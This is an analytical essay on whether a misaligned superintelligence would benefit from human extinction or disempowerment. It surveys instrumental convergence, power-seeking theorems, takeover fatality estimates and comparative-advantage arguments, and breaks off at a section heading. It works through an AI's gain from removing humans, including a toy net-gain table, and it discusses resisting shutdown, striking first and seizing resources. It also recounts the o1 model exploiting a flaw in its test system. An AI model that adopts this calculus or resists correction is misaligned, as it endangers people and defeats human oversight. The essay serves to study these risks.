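# Would advanced AI be better off without humans?

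## What it would mean for an AI to benefit from the absence of humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people for electricity, chips, buildings and repairs. But many researchers think a sufficiently advanced system could wipe people out or permanently take control of the world from them. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, released a one-sentence statement in which leading experts called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A common reply is that an AI capable of this would be clever enough to avoid it, because it would be destroying its own means of support. To judge that reply, we need to know whether an advanced AI would gain, by the measure of its own goals, if humans disappeared.

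An AI is aligned when its goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value. Almost by definition, a fully aligned AI would not be better off without humans. Such a system pursues human goals, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?*. If one of those goals is to keep people from harm, human extinction would defeat it. The question is open for a misaligned AI, whose goals give human welfare little or no weight, or conflict with it. It becomes pressing if that AI is also a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

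### Butler's conjecture

The idea that machines would have reason to keep people around goes back at least to *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler, then a young sheep farmer who would later write the novel *Erewhon*, thought that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people were building their own successors. He wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to "treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. They would need people to breed, feed and mend them, and to work their remains into new machines. Butler argued that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, a great many people would die too. In the same way, "were mankind to cease, the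 machines would be as badly off or even worse".

Butler's comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound, because people eat the sheep they depend on. Butler answered that machines cannot eat us, so his reassurance rests on the kind of service people would provide rather than on dependence itself. He also said the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, which he thought remote, though he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. He ended the letter by urging people to destroy every machine immediately.

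Butler is the source of this conjecture but a poor authority for it, because it is hard to know how much of it he believed. In a second article for the same newspaper in 1865, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he called it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings that would triumph over mankind, and described them instead as extra limbs of the human body. The chapter about machines in *Erewhon* grew out of the 1863 letter, and Butler told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he was only showing how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

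### The argument in steps

Modern writers still argue that machines would depend on humans, but without the machine biology. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without human inputs. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this, they argued, and try to preserve humanity, which is as basic to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. The Live Science article *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, which introduces a book by the writer Gregory Stock, similarly suggests that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful.

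The general claim, here called the interdependence argument, is that because humans and AI rely on each other, the loss of either would rarely benefit the other. Applied to the AI's side, it needs four premises:

1. The AI has goals that reach into the future, so it has reason to keep operating.
2. To keep operating and to act on its goals, it needs goods and services that people supply.
3. If people disappeared, nothing else would supply them in time.
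4. Whatever the AI gained from people's disappearance would be worth less to its goals than those goods and services.

The AI's goals would therefore fare worse without people. The list does not include human dependence on AI, which may explain why people would not want to lose AI but gives the AI no reason to keep people.

The argument requires the AI to have long-term goals, a premise that is easy to overlook. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that an AI without such goals may have no reason to avoid dooming itself, in which case the argument does not apply. This is not reassuring, because an AI whose only goal is to finish its present task has nothing to lose by wrecking its own supply lines. AI clearly does need supplies from humans today, so the argument depends mostly on the last two premises, which both concern what would happen in a world nobody has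 seen.

Disputes over AI and extinction seem to depend on claims of this kind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their analysis, about two-thirds of the root disagreements over extinction concerned causes or forecasts, and only about a fifth concerned present facts. One speaker made a version of the dependence argument, holding that a powerful AI would still need human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. This is a much weaker assurance than Butler's, since people would survive but civilisation would be in ruins.

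Even a sound version of the argument would show only that an AI would gain from the absence of humans. It would not show that the AI would act to bring that about. An AI might stand to gain but hold back because it was trained not to do so, or stand to lose but go ahead because it miscalculated. Nor would the argument show that the outcome would be good, since that depends on more than what the AI gains or loses.

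### Two senses of benefit

An AI benefits in the goal sense if its goals are better satisfied than they otherwise would have been. A chess program benefits in this way when its opponent blunders, even if it enjoys nothing. An AI benefits in the welfare sense if its own life goes better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, define wellbeing as what is good for an entity in itself and not merely as a means to something else. They add that not every such good counts as wellbeing. Growing is good for a plant, for example, but they do not credit plants with wellbeing.

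The goal sense does not require consciousness, because most theories of what it takes to have a goal do not mention subjective experience. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this account to the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town in which each character is a language model with a written memory and written goals. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Whether or not it felt anything, this goal explains why it met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan.

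On some theories of desire, such as the hedonic theory, a machine without experience would have no desires. The hedonic theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. But this affects only whether we may call the machine's states desires, not how the machine behaves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Developers train these systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, which work the same way with or without an inner life.

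The welfare sense is much less settled. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) disagreed about whether an artificial system could have welfare without experience. Supporters of the idea appealed to theories on which goals or preferences can be enough. Opponents mostly reported how confident they were and said little about those theories. If welfare is getting what one desires, the two senses largely coincide. But if welfare is pleasure, an AI that feels nothing could achieve its goals in a world without humans and be no better off. Because goals drive conduct, people's safety depends on whether an AI would benefit in the goal sense.

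### Three kinds of absence

"Absence" also has several possible meanings. In a sudden extinction, everyone dies within a short time. In a slow decline, the population shrinks over generations, as the horse population did after the car arrived. Horse numbers fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In disempowerment, people survive but lose the ability to shape their future. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise list loss of control over the future, disenfranchisement and extinction separately when they explain why a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, would be a catastrophe.

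Sudden human extinction, slow decline and disempowerment would affect an AI very differently. Sudden extinction cuts off every human service at once, while a slow decline leaves time to build replacements. Disempowerment may keep the services flowing while ending people's power to interfere, so an AI that would lose from extinction could gain from disempowerment. Any of the three could happen without an AI aiming at it. Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm as a by-product, as when an AI uses up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but bears the ants no malice.

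### The balance

Whether an AI gains is then a matter of adding up:

net gain = resources freed + threats removed − services lost − cost and risk of removal − value of keeping humans for later

Each term is measured by its effect on the AI's goals. Resources freed are the land, energy and materials that people now use. Threats removed are the things people might do to the AI, such as switching it off, retraining it or building a rival. Neither is likely to be zero if the instrumental convergence thesis is true, which holds that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival and acquiring resources. Services lost include mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the upkeep of all of them. The removal term covers the resources an attempt would use and the chance that it fails or wrecks the machinery the AI runs on. It drops out if people dwindle without the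 AI doing anything. The last term accounts for the chance that people might prove useful in ways the AI has not foreseen, since extinction is irreversible.

Whether an AI would benefit from the absence of humans depends on its best alternative, which need not be leaving people alone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. When the AI is so strong that people cannot escape, it takes some but not all of what they produce. An AI in that position would have to compare a world without people with one in which it keeps taking part of their output, and that alternative is harder to improve on than one in which people keep everything they produce.

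A toy case shows how much the alternative matters.

| Situation | Resources freed | Threats removed | Services lost | Cost and risk | Value of keeping | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need people; the alternative is to leave people alone | 2 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 1 | −24 |
| Machines do the work and removal is cheap; the alternative is to leave people alone | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +9 |
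| Machines do the work and removal is cheap; the alternative is to control people and keep them | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Removing people leaves the AI much worse off while machines still need them: 2 + 10 − 30 − 5 − 1 = −24. With the other terms fixed, removal would benefit the AI only if human services were worth less than 6. Once machines have replaced those services and removal is easy, the sum is 2 + 10 − 1 − 1 − 1 = +9. If the AI could instead control people and keep them, the threat would be gone either way, so the 10 would no longer count in favour of removal and the sum would be 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This assumes that controlling people takes nothing from the AI. If guarding them meant a loss of 3, removal would avoid that loss and come out ahead at +2.

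The numbers are invented and illustrate only that the sign depends on the date and on the alternative. The −1 in the last row also doesn't mean that people fare well, since they survive there as captives.

### Where the argument can fail

Four conditions can defeat the interdependence argument. The partner may be replaceable, a rival for resources, a threat, or needed only for a time.

Replaceability is the most disputed. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI would keep people for their usefulness only if they were the best way to achieve some preference it has, and that for almost any preference they are not. Even if an AI valued varied advice, it could design a range of minds that are more varied than humans and need fewer resources to run. The page's evidence includes chess, where a human and a machine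 together now play worse than the machine alone. That is thin support for so general a claim, because it covers only choosing moves and not the other work an AI might need from people, such as running power stations. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the counterexample of bees, which are far weaker than humans but supply pollination, a benefit "not trivial to replace". The bees show that weakness alone does not make a partner dispensable, although their usefulness protects them only as long as people lack a cheap substitute.

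Rivalry and threat increase what an AI would gain from the absence of humans. People and machines both use energy and matter, and the companion page on horses argues that a superintelligence could find more efficient uses for the matter in human bodies. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI anticipates that they may shut it down. Both sides may then have an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. A large enough threat can outweigh real dependence. In the first row of the table, raising the threat from 10 to 50 changes the total from −24 to +16, even though the AI relies on people as much as before.

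If an AI can replace people or no longer needs them, it loses less by their absence, but that alone gives it nothing to gain and so no reason to remove them. For the AI to be better off without them, people must also have something it could use, or be able to do something it has reason to prevent.

A temporary need differs from replaceability in that nothing has to take the partner's place. A builder needs scaffolding only until the wall stands. An AI might likewise need people only until they have helped build the first factories that run without them. Butler allowed for such an end with his machines that reproduce. Richards and colleagues also write that a superintelligence might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power, chipmaking and construction were all fully automated. They expect such automation to take a long time and to give people many chances to step in. Lo and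 Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, open with Butler's line about kind treatment and give it a conditional answer, partly because the dependence behind it may weaken as AI systems learn to maintain and copy themselves. An AI that expects its need to end has reason to treat people well until then, so its good conduct would be weak evidence of how it would treat them afterwards.

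## What an AI could gain, and what leaving humans alone would cost it

The argument that an AI would gain from the absence of people rests largely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reviews their examples. An agent values its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. Almost any final goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent is destroyed, so survival is useful to nearly every agent. Bostrom's stock example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would expect fewer paperclips if someone changed its goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. Money, energy, computing power and information help with almost any goal. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these instrumental goals.

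Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this conflates two claims, that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals and that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

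The claim about usefulness is enough to tell us whether an AI would gain, as long as we count all of the AI's goals. An AI that cared about people would have to count their deaths as a loss against whatever it acquired. The danger is clearest with an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

### How indifference could kill

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares asks what a wholly indifferent AI would do with the planet people live on. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. The Sun offers vastly more energy, but the AI would harvest both, provided the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. The AI could also kill people indirectly, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would cause Earth to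 freeze.

People are also a possible threat. If they have just built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a serious rival even if people themselves were not. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone. A commenter on his post replied that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. That is a good answer for an AI that already runs everything, but it is less convincing for a weaker one, which has few guards to spare and might lose everything if it missed one laboratory.

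Finally, people might die as a side effect of industry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate, and that this is more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, mentions boiling oceans. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which makes this more plausible. An AI could cause such a disaster even if it neither feared people nor wanted anything they have.

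### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. In their model, which Thorstad sets out in detail, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A state gives the agent more power if the agent can expect more reward from there, averaged over what the rewards might be. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. To find out what "most" reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues take an assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting assignments favour each option.

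Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in any of three states there. Each of the four final states has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shufflings, so a patient agent enters the room in the other three quarters. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open to the agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many shufflings favour the first choice as the second.

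The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally for its rewards, and it gives every shuffling of those rewards equal weight. It doesn't model people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad raises three objections. He argues that avoiding shutdown explains why a dangerous AI would be hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous in the first place. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has three, the best reward lies in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. This reverses the odds, although an agent in Dreamland does no more in the outside world than one that has shut down. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland,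 or a sensible agent would treat the nine Dreamland states much like the single shutdown state, in which case we learn little by counting states. Finally, he argues that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, so the count matters only if training could easily have produced those other versions.

These objections show that the theorem cannot support a forecast of human disempowerment, but they do not show that training will produce safe goals. Thorstad offers some evidence on that point. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do given the chance.

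The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quoted by Tarsney, raises a different objection. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, then power is useful by definition, and the thesis is uninteresting. In his formal work, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

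Tarsney defends a more limited claim. He considers an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. The agent has more power at one point than at another if it can bring about a wider range of prospects, meaning probability distributions over the outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws them at random, without favouring any outcome. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. If one path offers every prospect that another does and more, this agent is more likely than not to take it. If a path widens the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to take it and would run some risk to do so. Survival roughly fits the pattern, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

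Real choices seldom meet these conditions, because nearly every choice rules out some options. Tarsney also shows that we cannot rank many options by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. He expects the thesis to predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

An AI with open-ended goals would usually have a use for more resources and for not being stopped. This is the part of instrumental convergence that still holds. None of the theorems establishes how much harm the AI would do to get these things, which depends on what else it values.

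Tarsney's way of thinking about power also favours keeping people alive over extinction. An AI in complete control of living people can still kill them later, but an AI that has killed them may be unable to bring them back. Control therefore leaves the AI with all the options that extinction would, and more, except those it loses by using resources to keep people in the meantime. Whether extinction is worth more to it than control depends largely on how many resources it uses this way.

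### Earth's share of the sunlight

A common argument for optimism is that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and lies about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of sunlight that hits it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

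π(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI with collectors all around the Sun would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same share of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, is about $77.

Yudkowsky observes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Someone with no interest in a purchase won't make it, however cheap it is. Arnault could spend $77 about 2.2 billion times, and there are many more than 2.2 billion things he could spend it on. Yudkowsky doesn't think people could trade for the sunlight either, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they would produce more with it than the AI could.

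Some readers objected that Arnault does give to charity, and one thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. That may be true, but it supports Yudkowsky's narrower point, because the reason he would pay is that he cares, not that he is rich. Yudkowsky himself says that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it with much less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. The size of the solar system therefore matters much less to people's survival than whether the AI cares about them.

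The argument also holds only if the AI always has a use for more energy. An AI satisfied with a few gigawatts would lose nothing by letting sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training on hard problems produces persistence. During a security test of OpenAI's o1, the computer it was meant to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target and made the copy output the answer. An AI with modest aims might also build a more ambitious one to achieve them. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, it will want the rest of the sunlight if even one of them has no limit.

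The o1 case shows persistence at an assigned task, which isn't the same as wanting unlimited energy. The hundred-goals argument is stronger because it doesn't require the AI to be single-minded. But it also leaves some hope for people, since one of the hundred goals might be about them.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Christiano thinks an AI might care enough about people to spare them. He guesses that killing them would give it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, so even a faint preference for or against people would decide whether it did so. Human societies readily spend more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity, by his estimate) on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way. Because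 people will have created it and dealt with it, he sees no good reason to be confident that it would not care about them at all.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or because others would reward it for doing so. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

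Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation rather than look after existing people. He compares this with people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature so much that little of the original was left. *Niceness is unnatural* supports this expectation by arguing that human kindness depends on many details of how it evolved, so a very different mind with different details would probably not end up with anything people would recognise as kindness.

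The main question is how specific an AI's concern for humans must be to protect anyone. Wanting existing people to go on living is more specific than vaguely liking human-like things, but it requires much less than full alignment. Christiano's argument makes it hard to be sure that an AI would lack this wish, but it doesn't show that an AI would probably have it, because humans are the only advanced minds available for comparison. Soares says he is not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo.

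An AI that cares slightly about people might still not give up even a small share of its resources for them. That also depends on how it values additional resources. Suppose it could reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one to spare Earth. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, it will spare Earth only if it values humanity more than a whole galaxy, even though that galaxy is only a billionth of what it could have. If each further galaxy is worth less to it than the one before, the last may be worth almost nothing, and a very weak concern for people would be enough.

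### The cost of delay

The sunlight calculation describes an AI that can already use all of the Sun's energy. A new AI would start on Earth and would need Earth's metals, land and power to build machines that could reach resources elsewhere. If it had to work around people, its expansion would start more slowly.

Greenblatt thinks this delay would probably be the AI's main loss from keeping people alive. He estimates that it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping the planet in good condition would take more resources than keeping people in shelters. Storing people as software copies of their brains would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore choose shelters or software copies and still ruin the planet.

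These figures are guesses about a kind of industry nobody has seen, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If a month's delay loses a billionth, ten years' delay at the same rate would lose about 120 billionths, still a tiny share.

Impatience could overturn the conclusion. An AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent of the value of everything still to come by waiting a month, which is four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people.

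Competition between AI systems could have the same effect. A few days' lead makes almost no difference to the total resources AI systems can eventually reach, but it may decide which system gets them. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, AI systems would lose one of their main reasons to hurry.

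An AI might also have the motive and never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their main work. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would fail in the same way.

### Reasons to keep people other than their work

An AI might keep people for what it could learn from them. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a forum post, argues that an AI that wanted to learn and grow would value humans as a source of information, variety and new ideas. But an AI could be curious about people without caring about their welfare. A commenter on the post suggested that unhappy people differ from one another more than happy people do, so a curious AI that no longer needed humanity might put people into new but awful situations. It might also learn what it wanted from records or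 simulations instead of living people.

People could also serve as insurance against needs the AI has not foreseen. If keeping them takes a billionth of its resources, and it could lose everything without them, even a two-in-a-billion chance of needing them would make keeping them worthwhile. The AI would have to weigh this against the chance that people would harm it. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But a few thousand people might provide nearly as much insurance as eight billion.

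An AI might care about its reputation if it expected to meet other powerful agents, such as AI systems built by aliens. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would hear about it. Killing its creators might make the AI look treacherous, while sparing them would take few resources and make it seem trustworthy. Another commenter objected that humans would be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligence than rocks are, so other agents might not see killing them as a betrayal. Someone replied that an AI could not know in advance how strangers would judge it. The argument applies only if the AI believes that such strangers may exist and could find out what it did. Even then, it might not protect living people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of human brains and sell them to aliens.

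An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation built to test it. Alexey Turchin has raised this possibility in a message to future AI systems. Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of their own world could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have taken control, and give resources to those that treat humans kindly. If an AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that it was in such a test and would lose everything by killing people, its expected loss from killing them would be a millionth of everything. That is a thousand times the billionth it might give up by sparing them.

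But an AI could also imagine simulators who reward the opposite behaviour, and if it thought both kinds equally likely, they would cancel out. Greenblatt says it is unclear how the simulation argument works out, and that the AI would have to care about such considerations at all. Soares says the related idea that agents who can never meet might still cooperate has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

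Sparing people may require so little of an AI that these reasons could matter even if they are weak. But an AI could satisfy most of them by keeping a small population or an archive, which wouldn't protect most people alive today.

### Control, extinction and the chance of each

Much of what an AI could gain at humanity's expense would come from control, whether or not people survived.

| What the AI gains | From control | Extra gain from extinction |
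|---|---|---|
| Safety from shutdown and rival AI systems | Most of it | No guarding costs and no remaining risk of revolt |
| Land, energy and materials | All but what people need to live | What the survivors would have used |
| Speed of expansion | Freedom to build without permission | No delay from keeping people alive |

For a very powerful AI, the entries in the last column are probably tiny. For a weaker one, killing people may be a way to gain control. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI systems that take over are less powerful, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many. But an AI might want to keep human allies for a time. A weak AI may have both the most to gain and the most to lose from killing people, because it is also more likely to need them to run its power stations and factories.

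Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years as a result. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 per cent, and from AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition at 4 per cent. If industry did not cause extinction, he sees a 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself would. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die if humanity survives, which brings the expected death toll to around half of everyone alive. In an earlier discussion under Soares's post, he had put the chance of extinction at about one in three, before lowering it. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

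These are personal judgements, and Greenblatt describes his own as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. They depend heavily on how likely the AI is to care about people at all. Greenblatt put that chance at 85 per cent, while one reader of his notes put it at no more than 10 to 15. If 12 per cent replaces 85 in his calculation, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 68 per cent to about 10. Most takeovers would then end in mass death, unless the AI cared a great deal about people or did not want to expand.

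All these figures assume that a takeover has happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. Greenblatt's 75 per cent chance of avoiding extinction also includes futures in which most people die, and futures in which the survivors live only as software, provided they accepted it.

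## Whether human work would still be worth having

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them for their work, even if it could do all of that work better itself. This argument rests on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain why a country can gain from trading with another that is less productive at everything. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its partner would.

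### A trade that helps both sides

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short forum post, compares the energy that a person and an AI need to make cat videos and hamburgers. The version here replaces hamburgers with songs to keep food out of the arithmetic. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a song or a video. An AI uses 5 joules for a song and 20 for a video, so it is far more efficient at both.

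But the AI could make four songs with the energy it puts into one video, while the person could make only one. Suppose the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two songs. The person gets two songs for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the two songs instead of 20 to make the video itself. Any price between one and four songs would leave both better off.

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at everything. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to him, quotes his reasoning. Some constraint, such as chip manufacturing, will always limit the number of AI systems. If each system is busy with the most valuable work it can do, using one to draw portraits means giving up that work, so a person can earn a living by drawing portraits instead.

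### What the theorem leaves out

In Ricardo's example, each country compares trading with being on its own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison makes sense only if both countries can choose to be left alone. A dictator who ruled both would still want each to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the conquered country gained would depend on what he wanted.

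The AI in the example saves 10 joules on each video it buys. If it seized the 10,000 joules that the person spends on that video, it could make 500 videos. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, seizing the energy would be worth trying at any chance of success above one in a thousand. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a threshold of one in fifty thousand, which seems to leave out the lost trade. If people were able to fight back, the AI could lose much more than the trade in a failed attempt.

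Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's calculation of comparative advantage also assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. The calculation leaves out the cost of upkeep, such as the hay a horse eats, so an owner can't use it to decide whether the horse is worth feeding.

We can add upkeep to the example. A human body uses 100 watts, or 8.64 million joules a day. Suppose the person makes 100 videos a day, which takes a million of those joules, and uses the rest to stay alive. The AI has three ways to get 100 videos.

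| How the AI gets 100 videos a day | Joules the AI uses | Joules the person uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes them itself and leaves the person alone | 2,000 | 8,640,000 | 8,642,000 |
| Buys them from the person for 200 songs | 1,000 | 8,640,000 | 8,641,000 |
| Replaces the person with a machine | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Ricardo's theorem compares the first two rows, and trade saves 1,000 joules. Replacing the person saves more than 8.6 million joules a day. Even if building the machine took a billion joules, the savings would make up for that in about 116 days.

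Once replacement is possible, absolute advantage matters and comparative advantage no longer does. With upkeep included, each of the person's videos takes 86,400 joules, so the AI would lose by replacing the person only if its own videos took more than that. One condition of the theorem of comparative advantage, according to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, is that labour and other inputs cannot move between countries, but an AI could use much of the energy, land and metal that now support people. The example exaggerates how easily it could do so, because it treats all energy as equally useful to the AI, whereas a wheat field would first have to become a solar farm.

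The theorem also leaves out the effort of dealing with a slow partner. The AI in the example saves only 10 joules on a video, so it has no reason to trade if explaining what it wants takes more than that. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* adds that people would often do worse work with the same materials. One commenter on the horses post imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Accepting may leave the buyer worse off, however little the toddler charges.

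A reader of the reply to Smith objected that AI systems would be busy with such valuable work that people would still hire cheaper, clumsier humans. This is a fair answer to the worry about quality. But if an AI's time is that valuable, so is the time it spends explaining and checking human work.

Smith makes an exception for scarce resources. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners. People's livelihoods would then depend on governments, which could do little to protect them from an AI that had already taken over.

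### When wages fall below the price of food

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could fall that far. The essay, by Matthew Barnett, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. Adding AGI is like adding workers. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, or a × Y ÷ L. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, the wage halves, and technology would have to double to restore it.

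Barnett thinks that for many years technology could more than make up for it, because AGI would also speed up invention. But he doesn't think this could last. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, wages would fall towards the lowest level that can sustain a worker. In an economy of humans, that level is subsistence, because if wages fall any lower, people starve and labour becomes scarce again. If AI systems can do every job, it is the cost of running an AI, which may be less than a person needs to eat.

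Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. He acknowledges that laws might protect workers and that customers might prefer to hire people. His argument shows that the theory of comparative advantage can be true even when a person's work is worth less than the food they need to survive. This doesn't mean that everyone would starve, since people could live on property or benefits.

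### Restrepo's model

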